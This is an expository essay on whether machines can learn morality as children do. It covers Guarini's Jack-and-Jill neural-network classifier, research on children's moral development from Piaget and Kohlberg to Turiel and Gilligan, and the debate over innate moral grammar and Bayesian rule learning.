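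Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, answered the charge by Jackson, Pettit and Smith a year before their chapter appeared in print. He denied that learning moral concepts from instances requires the kind of similarity that only a generalist can accept, and he suggested neural networks as a possible mechanism. For this to work, Guarini (2013) explains in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, a network would have to generalise from the cases it had learned to new ones without general moral standards of any kind. It would still need a training procedure and an equation for its activations, but those aren't moral rules.

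Networks seem to help both sides. They help against Garfield's objection, because they regularly learn patterns that nobody can put into words. But once its training ends, a network computes a fixed function, so it always gives the same description the same verdict, and that function is itself a pattern in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's sense. Such a network therefore couldn't show that learning needs no pattern. At most, it could show that a learner needn't consult a stated principle, which leaves open whether anyone could state one.

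Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a standard "surveyable" if people could state it and reason with it. His example of an unsurveyable principle is one that fills a thousand encyclopaedia volumes. He notes that the Debian operating system had over 200 million lines of code, which would fill about the same number of volumes. So a computer might make good use of a principle that no person could reason with. Weinberger (2024), in *The Rise of Particulars*, makes the related point that machine learning in general often retains more of the detail that distinguishes one case from another than a human mind can grasp.

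### Jack and Jill

According to Wallach's *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (2007), Guarini trained his first network on 22 cases. He labelled a case where Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved as permissible, and one where Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money as impermissible. The trained network was "relatively good" at classifying 38 further cases.

The network could also develop a bias for or against one sex unless the training set included matching cases with Jack and Jill in each role. If Jack kills for money in training and Jill kills only in self-defence, for example, the name "Jack" predicts the label "impermissible" just as well as the motive does, and the training data don't show which of the two matters. Wallach thought it an open question whether larger sets of cases would remove such biases.

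These figures apply only to the first experiment. *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) describes a later version, which Guarini called the Moral Case Classifier. It was trained on 59 cases and tested on 267 more. In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. There are six possible motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and eight possible consequences. A case can have several of each or none, though every training case had at least one motive or consequence. With at most one motive and one consequence, there are only 2 × 2 × 7 × 9 = 252 possible cases, so the network dealt with a very narrow range of moral situations.

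The network has eight input units, 24 hidden units, 24 "context" units and one output unit. It receives a case one phrase at a time, with each phrase encoded as a fixed pattern of numbers across the input units. For "Jack kills Jill; the lives of many innocents are saved", the pattern for "Jack" goes in first. The hidden units respond, and the context units store a copy of their response. When "kills" goes in, the hidden units respond to it together with the stored copy, and the same happens with "Jill" and with the consequence. Without this simple form of memory, the output would depend only on the last phrase. By the end, the hidden layer represents the whole case, and the output unit should give 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it isn't.

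Guarini compared two ways of training a network. In "straight" training, the target is 0 until the network has received the whole case, and then the trainer supplies a verdict. In "subcase" training, the network gets a target for the part of the case it has received so far. Subcase training worked far better. Some networks learned the task only with subcase training, and the others always learned it faster that way. This supports Churchland's view that learners do better when simple distinctions come before subtle ones, although the simple cases here were just unfinished versions of the complicated ones.

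Guarini doesn't report an overall accuracy for the 267 test cases, but he does report results for one important group of 66. The network classified all 33 cases in which someone kills and thereby gets free of an imposed burden as impermissible. It classified all 33 cases in which someone gets free of a burden by allowing the other person to die as permissible. Both results match the training labels, though the training set had only four cases of each kind. So the network generalised, at least over this quarter of the test. But Guarini had already picked out the relevant features and given each one its own code, whereas a child who sees two people fighting has to work out for herself that one of them is acting in self-defence.

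He also doesn't compare the network with a single unit that adds up weighted features, so it's unclear how much of the moral task needed a hidden layer. The network didn't train reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units, but it may have needed some of those just to store the phrases.

### Inside the hidden layer

The cases about burdens come from a 1971 thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who needs their kidneys to survive. Most people think it would be permissible to disconnect themselves, even though the violinist will die. Thomson argued that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Some people who reject abortion in such cases have found the argument unsettling, and a few have changed their minds. Guarini wanted to know how someone could reach opposite verdicts on two cases and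 still find them alike.

He looked at the patterns the cases produced across the 24 hidden units. The network had arranged the cases by similarity as a by-product of learning to classify them, although he had given it no information about which cases were alike. The direction in which the cases varied most separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents tended to move a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering tended to move it towards the permissible end.

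In one odd case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and as a result avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The case stands for a very difficult pregnancy after rape, with Jack as the fetus. The network's output was "impermissible", as its training required, but in the hidden layer the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

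"Closer" here means Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a cluster's centre relative to the cluster's spread in that direction. Suppose one cluster is centred on 0 with a spread of 4, and another is centred on 10 with a spread of 1. A point at 6 is 6/4 = 1.5 spreads from the first centre and 4/1 = 4 spreads from the second, so it is closer to the first cluster by this measure, even though it is closer to the second by ordinary distance.

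Guarini explains the odd case by the network's two sets of weights. In both sets, killing counts against the act and freedom from a burden counts for it. Freedom from a burden outweighs killing in the weights leading into the hidden layer, but killing outweighs freedom in the weights leading out of it. He also tested the two features separately. The network classified the bare case "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, although it had never trained on that case. When he replaced the action with a meaningless pattern and kept "freedom from imposed burden results", the output was "permissible".

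Guarini takes this as evidence against an extreme form of holism, which treats killing-to-be-free as an indivisible whole. If it were one, there would be no reason for the case to lie near permissible ones, since all the training and test cases of that kind had come out impermissible. The argument is plausible for this network. However, a widely scattered cluster is near to more points under Mahalanobis distance, so the result may partly reflect how scattered the permissible cases were. Guarini accepts that other measures could give different results, but he thinks any sensible account of similarity will still need features that contribute separately.

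### What Guarini concluded about principles

Guarini distinguishes two ways of understanding a rule like "killing is wrong". As a total standard, it means that if Jack killed Jill, he did wrong, whatever else is true. As a contributory standard, it means only that killing counts against an act, and something else may outweigh it. In the version Guarini prefers, killing always counts against an act, but how much it counts can vary. Planning a killing makes it worse in a bank robbery, but may make it less bad in a defensive war, where careful planning can help keep the killing from getting out of hand. He thinks his network is best understood as containing contributory standards, although nobody wrote them down and the network doesn't look them up.

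So Guarini disagrees with Dancy, who rejects contributory standards along with all the others. He argues that if killing had no tendency to count for or against an act outside particular cases, a learner would have to store each verdict separately and could not classify a new case. Dancy saw this difficulty and allowed features to have a default direction, which the context can reverse. On his view, a feature needs explanation only when it does not count in its default direction.

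Guarini tests this with three cases about a large man stuck in the only exit of a cave, with many people trapped behind him. To escape, they must kill him in the first case, wound him badly in the second, and only ask him to make an effort in the third. Even if all three acts are permissible, the killing seems much more like the wounding than like the request. This makes sense if killing still counts against the act when the lives saved outweigh it, but it's hard to explain if the good outcome cancels the badness of killing. Guarini adds that people often want to hear why killing still counts against the act here, though on Dancy's test no explanation should be needed.

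The example about pleasure and cruelty is harder for Guarini, because in it cruelty both counts against an act and reverses the effect of pleasure. He admits that contributory standards run into trouble when one contributor can switch another on or off, since considering a feature alone then doesn't show which way it counts. The features he lists from his own cases, such as killing, revenge and self-defence, nearly always count the same way. A network trained on them had little chance to learn a reversal, so the steady directions in its hidden layer may reflect his choice of cases more than anything about moral learning.

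Guarini doesn't claim to have refuted particularism. He suggests that learning might require strong general tendencies whose exceptions are too numerous for anyone to list in full, which would partly support both particularists and their opponents. He says that he hasn't shown this, and that a network of 57 units is not a realistic model of a brain. In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics*, Guarini (2011) says his aim was to understand how people reason about ethics, not to equip robots with that reasoning.

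### Changing a verdict and giving a reason

In his paper for the 2005 symposium, Guarini also considered what he called the contrast-case method for testing and revising verdicts. A person compares two cases that differ in a single feature but get different verdicts, and asks whether that feature can justify the difference. In the cases about burdens, the feature is whether Jill kills Jack or allows him to die. Someone who decides that this shouldn't matter has to change one of the verdicts, while someone who thinks it should matter has to say why. Either answer involves a general claim about killing and allowing to die, which looks a lot like a principle. Guarini concluded that particularists have some insights but may underestimate the role of certain principles.

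His networks couldn't use this method themselves. They processed one case at a time without comparing it with others, their weights changed only when a trainer supplied targets, and they output only a verdict. According to Wallach, Guarini thought that more developed artificial moral agents would need to derive principles and give reasons for their verdicts.

In the odd case about Jill, the network's hidden layer and its output don't match. If something similar happens in people, it might explain why Thomson's argument can change minds, because a person can notice that a case she condemns strikes her as similar to one she accepts. The network has no mechanism for detecting the mismatch. Guarini sketched, but didn't build, a second system that would read the hidden layer and describe what it found in words. Its description could be wrong, and then a new example might be surprising.

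He expects such reflection to deal with only a few cases at a time. With a hundred cases, there are a million possible statements of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other". Checking a hundred of these statements for consistency with a full truth table would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, while the universe is about 10¹⁷ seconds old. Cleverer methods would need fewer steps, but people clearly don't do anything like this when they argue. They accept that two cases are similar, and then treat them alike or point to a difference.

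Learning new concepts is another problem. Guarini compares a rape with an enslavement. Descriptions of the two might have no words in common, and someone who has never thought about autonomy may see no similarity except that both are wrong. Once she has the concept, the two acts look much more alike, and the change can be sudden. His network could learn the concept only if someone rewrote the cases to mention autonomy and trained it again on them. He doubts that a handful of new cases would be enough. Children acquire concepts such as fairness, privacy and consent over many years, so a model of moral development would need some way to acquire new concepts too.

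Guarini later returned to the way cases are presented in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko, 2016), which compared a network whose verdicts could depend on the order in which it received information with one whose verdicts could not. The network subject to order effects learned better and coped better with noisy input, even though such effects seem like a defect, since the facts of a case are the same in any order. The same mechanism may therefore produce both a useful ability and a bias, in which case removing the bias could also weaken the ability.

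### Evolved networks

Don Howard and Ioan Muntean took up Guarini's idea that a moral machine should learn patterns from data instead of following rules. In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016), they propose an agent that starts with data about how people typically behave and learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. They recommend building it with neuroevolution. In the simplest form of neuroevolution, a programmer creates many networks with random weights, scores each one on the task, discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. Some methods also let the number of units and connections change from one generation to the next, so the programmer doesn't have to choose a fixed size in advance, such as Guarini's 24 hidden units.

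In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean (2017) develop the model further and present it as an illustration of both particularism and virtue ethics. They give a fundamental role to the development of dispositions, or settled tendencies to act in certain ways. At least in ambition, this is closer to Aristotle than anything in Guarini's networks.

Very little of the design has been tested. According to its summary, the paper only briefly assesses an example based on the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "lifeboat ethics" and an extension to NEAT. In the lifeboat example, people in a boat with limited room must decide whom to let aboard. NEAT is a method that evolves a network's structure along with its weights. The 2016 paper describes the agent as "supposedly able" to handle new situations consistently with its training data. Guarini's networks are much simpler, but he trained them and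 reported how they handled new cases.

If networks are scored on how well they agree with data about typical behaviour, the winning network will be the one that best matches what people usually do, whether or not they ought to do it.

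## What develops when a child develops morally?

A child has to notice the motives and outcomes that Guarini coded for his networks, and also come to care about them. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) write in *Moral Development* that most definitions of morality include concerns with other people's welfare, rights and fair treatment, along with the reasoning, judgements, emotions and actions that reflect those concerns. Of these, a classifier of moral cases models only the judgements.

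### The first three years

Newborn babies cry more when they hear another newborn cry, though this may be only emotional contagion. *Development of Moral Cognition* (Forbes, Kaufman and Killen, 2024) describes a study that followed infants from three to eighteen months. Some three-month-olds already seemed concerned when another person was upset, and early differences in concern predicted how helpful the children were at eighteen months. By their second birthday, most children sometimes try to comfort someone in distress.

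Between 12 and 18 months, children start picking up things adults have dropped. They also hit people more often, and their families respond strongly to both. In another experiment that Forbes and colleagues report, parents' praise and encouragement made infants help more on the next occasion at the beginning of the second year, but made no difference by the end of it. Adult approval is probably the closest thing in a small child's life to the target a trainer sets for a neural network, and in this experiment it mattered most while helping was new. Researchers disagree about whether babies also prefer helpful puppets to obstructive ones, and whether such a preference would be inborn.

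Guilt is harder to detect, because a toddler who mends a broken toy may feel guilty, feel sorry for the owner or just like mending things. In 2016 Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello separated these possibilities in an experiment with 62 two-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds. They varied whether the child had caused a mishap and whether it harmed anyone. The two-year-olds did more to repair the damage when it harmed someone, whether or not they had caused it. The three-year-olds did the most when they had caused the harm. It therefore seems that sympathy develops first and guilt follows by about age three.

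Three-year-olds also object when a puppet damages another puppet's belongings, even though they have lost nothing themselves. Some use the language of rules, which suggests they think the puppet did something wrong and not just something they dislike.

### Piaget's marbles and broken cups

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist whose stages Wallach considered as a curriculum for machines, began his study of moral development with the game of marbles. He asked boys to teach him the game, then asked where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Younger boys thought the rules came from their elders and had to stay as they were, while older boys thought the players could change them if everybody agreed.

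Piaget found a similar change when he asked children about lying. Younger children told him that lies were "naughty words", according to MoralEdK12's *Moral Development and Education*, and could rarely say what was wrong with them except that adults forbade them. Older children explained that a liar means to deceive, whereas someone who makes a mistake doesn't. Piaget called the earlier outlook heteronomous, meaning that the rules come from someone else. He thought children outgrow it mainly through dealing with other children. Two children who want the same marble have to find terms both will accept, whereas a parent can simply end an argument.

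In another of Piaget's tasks, a well-meaning child accidentally breaks fifteen cups, and a second child breaks one cup while misbehaving. Children of six or seven tended to call the first child naughtier, while older children tended to choose the second. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* reports that later research confirmed this shift from outcomes to intentions but placed it in the late preschool years, and found that even three-year-olds can consider intentions when the task is simple enough. In Piaget's version, the child being tested has to remember two motives while thinking about a large pile of broken cups. According to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, children between three and five can tell deliberate harm from accidental harm when the story makes the motives obvious and the damage less striking.

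So Piaget seems to have been right about the direction of change but wrong about its timing. Part of what develops is the ability to work out what someone else knew or wanted, which is not specifically moral. A child who can't yet do this will misjudge an accident, however much she cares about fairness.

### Kohlberg's dilemmas

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, extended Piaget's approach to adolescents and adults. In his most famous dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer and a druggist is selling the only drug that might save her for ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, so he breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done this, kept asking why, and scored the reasons they gave rather than whether they approved of the theft.

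He sorted the reasons into three levels, each with two stages. At the preconventional level, people think about punishment and advantage. They may say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he will go to prison, or that he should because he needs his wife. At the conventional level, they think about what their family or society expects, so they may say that a good husband would do it or that nobody should break the law. At the postconventional level, they appeal to principles for judging the law itself, such as the priority of life over property. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Universal Morality*, the preconventional level usually lasts until about age nine, the conventional level usually begins in early adolescence, and only a few people fully reach the postconventional level.

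Kohlberg claimed that people go through the stages in order and never skip one. To test this, he followed 72 boys, aged 10 to 16 at the start, for twenty years. He and his colleagues published the results for 58 of them in 1983. None of the 58 had skipped a stage, and only about 4% of the retests showed a move backwards.

Kohlberg's interviews measure what people can put into words, so a ten-year-old who is very good at consoling her friends but can't explain what she does will get a low score. If Churchland is right that much moral knowledge is skill, the interviews miss a good deal of it.

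### Rules that a teacher can't cancel

According to Kohlberg, children under about six think "wrong" means little more than "likely to bring punishment". His student Elliot Turiel doubted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the test Turiel developed in the 1970s. A child hears about someone breaking a rule, perhaps by pushing another child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school. The interviewer asks whether this was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong at another school or if the head teacher said there was no rule against it. If the child thinks the act is wrong everywhere and whatever the authorities say, Turiel counts her judgement as moral. If she thinks its wrongness depends on local rules, he counts her judgement as conventional.

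By their fourth birthday, and often earlier, most children say that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, "because it hurts", but that wearing pyjamas to school is fine if the school permits it. Judith Smetana, who did much of the research on preschoolers, and her colleagues found that children's understanding that some acts are wrong whatever an authority says improves markedly over a single year between about two and a half and four. Children usually start to judge psychological harm in this way later, at around five or six.

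Researchers have asked similar questions of 268 children aged five to ten in Canada, India, Iran and Korea. The moral transgressions were hitting a child, calling a child a bad name and tearing up a child's drawing. The conventional ones included wearing a bathing suit to school and calling a teacher by her first name. The children rated each act on a six-point scale of frowning and smiling faces, then said whether it would be okay in a faraway country, if there were no rule against it, or if everyone did it.

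The 80 Canadian children rated the moral transgressions as worse than the conventional ones and allowed fewer exceptions to them. The 84 Iranian children rated both kinds about equally bad. But one of the conventional transgressions, wearing a bathing suit to school, could get someone into legal trouble in Iran. The researchers therefore tested another 63 Iranian children with extra items that broke a local custom but no law or religious rule, such as wearing house slippers to a party. These children rated the extra items as more acceptable than the moral transgressions and more often excused them in other circumstances, which showed that they did distinguish morality from convention when the conventions were suited to Iran.

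Turiel thought children work out moral rules from what they see happen. Observations of 98 transgressions in four preschools fit this idea. When a child grabs a toy, its owner responds immediately, and the response shows what was wrong with grabbing it. If she puts the toy back on the wrong shelf, nobody suffers, so she can learn that this was wrong only from someone who knows the rule.

Turiel says the child compares what happened with what would have happened without the push, and prefers the version in which nobody gets hurt. However, this doesn't explain why she prefers it, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises. She can work out by reasoning that the push caused the bruise, but she also has to care that someone was hurt.

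Turiel's claim that morality is about harm, justice and rights is more controversial than his findings about small children. The anthropologist Richard Shweder found that orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar considered it a serious moral wrong for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these people believed the meal would harm the father by denying his soul salvation. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt then asked Americans and Brazilians about acts he had designed to be harmless, such as a family eating its own dog after a car had killed it. Many people, especially those of lower social status, still said these acts were wrong everywhere. Haidt's questions differed from Turiel's, but two recent studies with wording closer to Turiel's also found that people moralise acts they consider harmless. The boundary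 of morality therefore seems to vary between cultures more than Turiel allowed, although young children still don't treat all rules alike.

### Fairness when it costs something

Three- and five-year-olds protest about unfair divisions, even when the unfairness benefits them. Between six and eight, children strongly prefer equal shares. Dahl and Srinivasan describe three sources of later change. Children acquire new concerns, such as political rights. They get better at weighing concerns against one another, so they accept that unequal shares are sometimes fair. They also learn facts, such as why some people are poor, that change how their existing concerns apply.

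Elenbaas and Killen told American children about a shortage of medical supplies at hospitals that served either Black or white children. The 10- and 11-year-olds judged the inequality more harshly than the five- and six-year-olds. When the children distributed new supplies, the older ones did more than the younger ones to correct the inequality, but only if the hospital serving Black children had the shortage. The older children were also more aware of the wealth gap between Black and white Americans, which may explain the difference.

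Children find it harder to be fair when they would lose by it. Rizzo and Killen randomly gave children aged three to eight an advantage or a disadvantage. The disadvantaged children judged the inequality more negatively. With age, the advantaged children became less likely to make the inequality worse, but few corrected it, even among the oldest. British teenagers in an unfairly favoured group also rarely gave up their advantage, even when their group approved of doing so.

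It is also easier to say that a teacher can't make hitting acceptable than to refuse a teacher's order. Children do sometimes resist peer pressure. In one experiment, two children working with the researchers wanted to keep a cereal bar from an absent child. Five-year-olds who learned that the absent child was hungry gave that child the bar anyway. But Dahl and Srinivasan note that cultures differ over whether an authority's orders can justify using force.

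### Care, empathy and intuition

Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, noticed that his standard for everyone's moral development came from a long study of boys. Her book *In a Different Voice* (1982) compares two eleven-year-olds' responses to the Heinz dilemma. Jake says that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy worries about what will happen to the marriage if Heinz goes to prison, and thinks that he and the druggist should talk until they find another way. Kohlberg's scheme gives Jake the higher score. Gilligan thought that Amy was reasoning just as seriously, but about care and relationships instead of rights. She associated this kind of reasoning with women, but a 2000 meta-analysis by Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde found only small differences between the sexes. Her criticism of the scoring doesn't depend on a sex difference,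 because the scheme would also miss reasoning about care in boys.

Martin Hoffman's theory of empathy helps explain why a child cares when someone else is hurt. In his account, babies become distressed when others are, without clearly knowing whose distress it is. Early in their second year they try to help, but offer what they would find comforting themselves. Hoffman describes a boy who fetched his own mother for a crying friend, although the friend's mother was in the room. Later, children recognise that other people have different needs, and eventually they can feel concern about somebody's whole life, or about people they have never met. Parents can turn this empathy into guilt by pointing out that the child caused the distress, as in "She's crying because you pushed her".

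Hoffman also recognised that people empathise more with family, with people like themselves and with whoever is in front of them, so he thought empathy needed principles of justice to correct this bias.

Haidt went further in 2001, arguing that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people mostly reason afterwards, to defend a verdict they have already reached. When an interviewer rebutted each of their reasons for condemning a harmless taboo violation, many people admitted they had no reasons left but didn't change their minds. This is good evidence that reasons don't always produce verdicts, but weaker evidence about everyday disagreements, since Haidt had removed the usual reasons from the cases he used. Most scholars now think that moral judgement depends on both intuitive and controlled processes, according to *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement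 with Metacognitive Training*. A quick intuition may also come from earlier reasoning, as when someone who became a vegetarian after much thought is later disgusted by the smell of bacon.

### What remains of the stages

Kohlberg's order holds up fairly well for how people discuss hard dilemmas. As they grow older, they talk less about punishment and more about relationships, institutions and sometimes principles. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found the lower and middle stages, in the expected order, almost everywhere. Postconventional reasoning was rare, and he found none in traditional village societies. This is more likely because Kohlberg's scoring favours the kind of principles that educated city people talk about than because villagers lack principles.

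Kohlberg's account of small children has not survived, because they distinguish between rules much earlier than it allows. People also don't seem to reason at the same stage in everything they do. The same person may give a conventional reason about the Heinz dilemma and a preconventional one about drink-driving. Piaget's emphasis on children's dealings with their equals has lasted better. Many psychologists still think that children build moral ideas by making sense of their relationships, and that this is how they can come to disagree with their parents.

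Most of the evidence about the ages at which children develop morally comes from a few rich countries. In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) studied how four cooperative behaviours develop, including fairness, trustworthiness and forgiveness. In Duke University's account of the research, Amir concluded, "There's no culture-free development." The ages given here are therefore rough guides.

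### Why good judgement isn't enough

In the 1980s, the psychologist James Rest proposed that moral conduct depends on four components. Suppose some boys hide a new girl's coat and a classmate sees them. He may not notice that she is upset, which would be a failure of sensitivity. He may notice but think hiding the coat is a fair joke, which would be a failure of judgement. He may think it is wrong but care more about staying friends with the boys, which would be a failure of motivation. Or he may decide to speak up and then lose his nerve, which would be a failure of character, Rest's term for the strength to carry out such a decision.

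Judgement alone is a poor predictor of conduct, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose each of the four components works 80% of the time, independently of the others. Then all four work 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time, and perfect judgement would raise this only to 0.8³, or about 51%. These numbers are invented and the components surely affect one another, but studies of real people also find a modest relationship between judgement and conduct. Kohlberg-style scores typically have a correlation of about 0.3 with conduct, so they account for roughly 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in how people behave.

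In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson showed that whether people help can depend on how hurried they are, and not only on their moral judgement. They sent 40 students at a theological seminary to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, but only 10% of those in a hurry did. Being on the way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan, as some of the students were, made no significant difference.

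Motivation also develops. Most four-year-olds know that stealing sweets is wrong, but say that a child who gets away with it will feel happy. By eight, most expect the thief to feel bad. Over later childhood and adolescence, being honest or kind can become part of how someone sees herself. The psychologist Augusto Blasi thought that this sense of oneself as a moral person leads people to act on their moral judgements, because acting badly then feels like betraying who they are. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 111 studies, Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer found a modest correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour.

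### Six capacities

Rest's components describe a single decision. They cover little of how people give reasons to others or improve over the years. In *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland (2015) lists four brain processes on which morality depends. The first is caring, which she thinks develops in the young through parental care. The others are learning local practices, recognising what others think and feel, and solving social problems.

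A measure of moral learning also must not assume that one moral theory is correct. Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, suggests looking for features of moral thinking that most theories share: it aims to be impartial, general, consistent and independent of any special authority; it guides action; and it treats harm and benefit as relevant in themselves. He also thinks moral learning can go beyond a community's existing norms and produce new moral concepts, so agreement with those norms is not enough to measure it.

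These accounts and the evidence from children suggest six capacities to look for in any moral learner:

- Noticing what matters morally, without anyone pointing it out. The classmate has to see that the girl is upset before he can judge anything.
- Judging new cases by the considerations that matter, such as intention and harm, even when a rule or an authority points the other way.
- Giving reasons that really bear on the judgement, and revising the judgement when a reason turns out to be bad.
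- Caring about what happens to others for their sake, including the concern that leads a three-year-old to repair the damage she has caused.
- Acting accordingly when it is costly, tiring or unpopular, and when nobody is checking.
- Continuing to learn with others, by taking their complaints seriously and sometimes showing them that they are wrong.

Nobody has all six in full. Most adults, for example, would do badly on the fifth if they were running late. But most four-year-olds have at least the beginnings of each.

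## Must some moral knowledge be innate?

Parents often tell small children to share and not to hit. They rarely explain the difference between hurting someone as a means to an end and hurting someone as a side effect, yet children grow up to draw such distinctions. Nativists think this is because some moral knowledge is innate. If they are right, a neural network that starts without that knowledge may be unable to learn morality as a child does.

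### Mikhail's argument

The argument for innate moral knowledge comes from linguistics. An English-speaking child learns to turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" by moving "is" to the front. With "The man who is tall is happy", she could move either "is", and moving the first one gives "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children hardly ever say this, although nobody has told them not to. Noam Chomsky concluded that children know more about grammar than they could have learned from what they hear, so some of that knowledge must be innate. Philosophers call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

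The legal scholar John Mikhail has spent much of his career applying Chomsky's ideas about language to morality. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke adapted three of Chomsky's questions: what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it and how they use it.

Much of his evidence comes from trolley problems. In one, a runaway train is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think this is permissible. In another, the only way to stop the train is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think this is wrong, although it would also kill one person and save five.

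*Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) explains both verdicts by two legal rules that people know without being able to state them. The first forbids intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact with someone who hasn't agreed to it. The second, the principle of double effect, can permit an otherwise forbidden act if the harm is only a side effect of achieving a greater good and there is no better way to achieve it. Pushing the man is battery, and the collision with his body is the means of stopping the train, so the principle can't excuse it. The bystander at the switch doesn't use the man on the side track as a means, so his death is a side effect and the principle permits turning the train.

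To apply these rules, people have to work out which events are ends, means or side effects, because this information isn't in the story. Neither is the bystander's intention. He may want to save the five, or he may have a grudge against the man on the side track and use the five as an excuse to kill him. People seem to assume a good intention unless something suggests otherwise, and a child would have to acquire that assumption too.

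Mikhail then argues that nobody teaches children any of this. The philosopher Chandra Sripada had criticised moral nativism, and Mikhail replied in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008) that Sripada seemed to be thinking of simple commands like "share your toys". According to Mikhail, even young children's moral knowledge is more like a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, tort, contract and agency. He argues that neither instruction nor any known kind of imitation or socialisation can explain how they acquire it, and that this is a reason to think it may be innate. More recently, Mahlmann also used the poverty of the stimulus to defend nativism in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* (2023), and he lists justice, duties of care and respect for human beings among the principles behind moral judgement.

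### How poor is the evidence?

Mikhail's rules fit the trolley verdicts well, but this doesn't show that people have the rules in their heads, just as a thrown ball follows a parabola without containing the equation for one. Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, reviewed the rival explanations and found that most treat the principle as an accidental by-product of how the mind works. For example, someone who plans to push the man has to think about the harm, because it is a step in her plan, whereas someone at the switch can think only about saving the five. The two cases will then feel different to anyone who can make plans and finds it unpleasant to think about harming a person. On this explanation, a child wouldn't need to learn or inherit a principle of double effect to respond differently to the two cases.

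Children also receive evidence beyond a list of commands, such as other children's protests. Heyes (2019) points out in *Is Morality a Gadget?* that children can learn from other people without explicit instruction, because adults reveal their moral attitudes through their tone of voice and choice of words. For example, a father who comforts his daughter by saying "Poor thing, she didn't see the cup" unintentionally teaches her brother something about accidents.

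Railton's more general objection starts from language. Before a baby could use an innate grammar, she would have to pick speech out from other noises, divide it into units that recur even though every speaker sounds different, and guess what adults are referring to. Babies manage all this with very little instruction. Railton thinks that supposing an innate module for each of these skills only postpones the problem, because the baby would need further skills to use those modules. If general learning can get her that far on so little evidence, she may be able to learn the rest the same way.

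Even if Mikhail is right about children, his conclusion doesn't extend to every learner. Language models produce grammatical questions without any built-in grammar, but they train on vastly more words than a child hears. So Chomsky's argument can at most show that a learner without built-in grammar couldn't learn it from as little evidence as a child gets. The moral argument has the same limit, since a network might learn the distinction between means and side effects from millions of examples. But it would then have learned the distinction differently from a child who acquires it from a few hundred.

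Mikhail wrote in 2007 that none of the evidence for an innate moral faculty was conclusive, but that taken together it gave the idea "at least modest support".

### Learning a narrow rule from a few examples

Mikhail's argument depends on the lack of a good explanation of how children could learn such distinctions. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation for a related distinction, between causing a bad outcome and allowing it. The explanation uses Bayesian learning, in which a learner considers several hypotheses and becomes more confident in those that make the evidence more likely.

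Suppose a nursery has a rule about mud. The rule might be narrow ("don't bring mud in") or broad ("don't let there be mud on the carpet"). A child who leaves somebody else's mud on the carpet breaks only the broad rule. If there are five ways of bringing mud in and five ways of leaving it on the carpet, the narrow rule covers five kinds of case and the broad rule covers ten. A new girl sees a teacher scold four children, all of whom brought mud in.

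These four violations are ambiguous, since each of them breaks both rules. But if the rule is narrow and all its violations are equally likely, each one she sees had a probability of 1/5. If it is broad, each had a probability of 1/10. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by

(1/5)⁴ ÷ (1/10)⁴ = (10/5)⁴ = 16 to 1.

If she thought the two rules equally likely at first, she should now be about 94% (16/17) sure of the narrow one. If the teacher cared about the state of the carpet, it would be an odd coincidence that she never scolded anyone for leaving mud there. One such scolding would rule out the narrow rule.

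A child who hears an unfamiliar word three times, each time for a Dalmatian, will guess that it means "Dalmatian", because if it meant "dog" she would probably have heard it used for another breed by now. Statisticians call this the size principle. Nichols (2015), in *Rational learners and moral rules*, credits its use in word learning to Xu and Tenenbaum.

The calculation assumes that the girl sees a fair sample of the violations. If teachers care about both kinds but notice only children who walk in with muddy boots, she would see the same four scoldings under either rule and could not work out from them which rule is correct. Real life may well be like this, since harmful acts are usually easier to spot than harmful omissions.

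Nichols and colleagues also ran experiments, described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016). Participants saw examples of people breaking an unknown rule, then decided whether new cases broke it too. When the examples were acts that caused a certain outcome, participants extended the rule to other acts that caused that outcome, but not to failures to prevent it.

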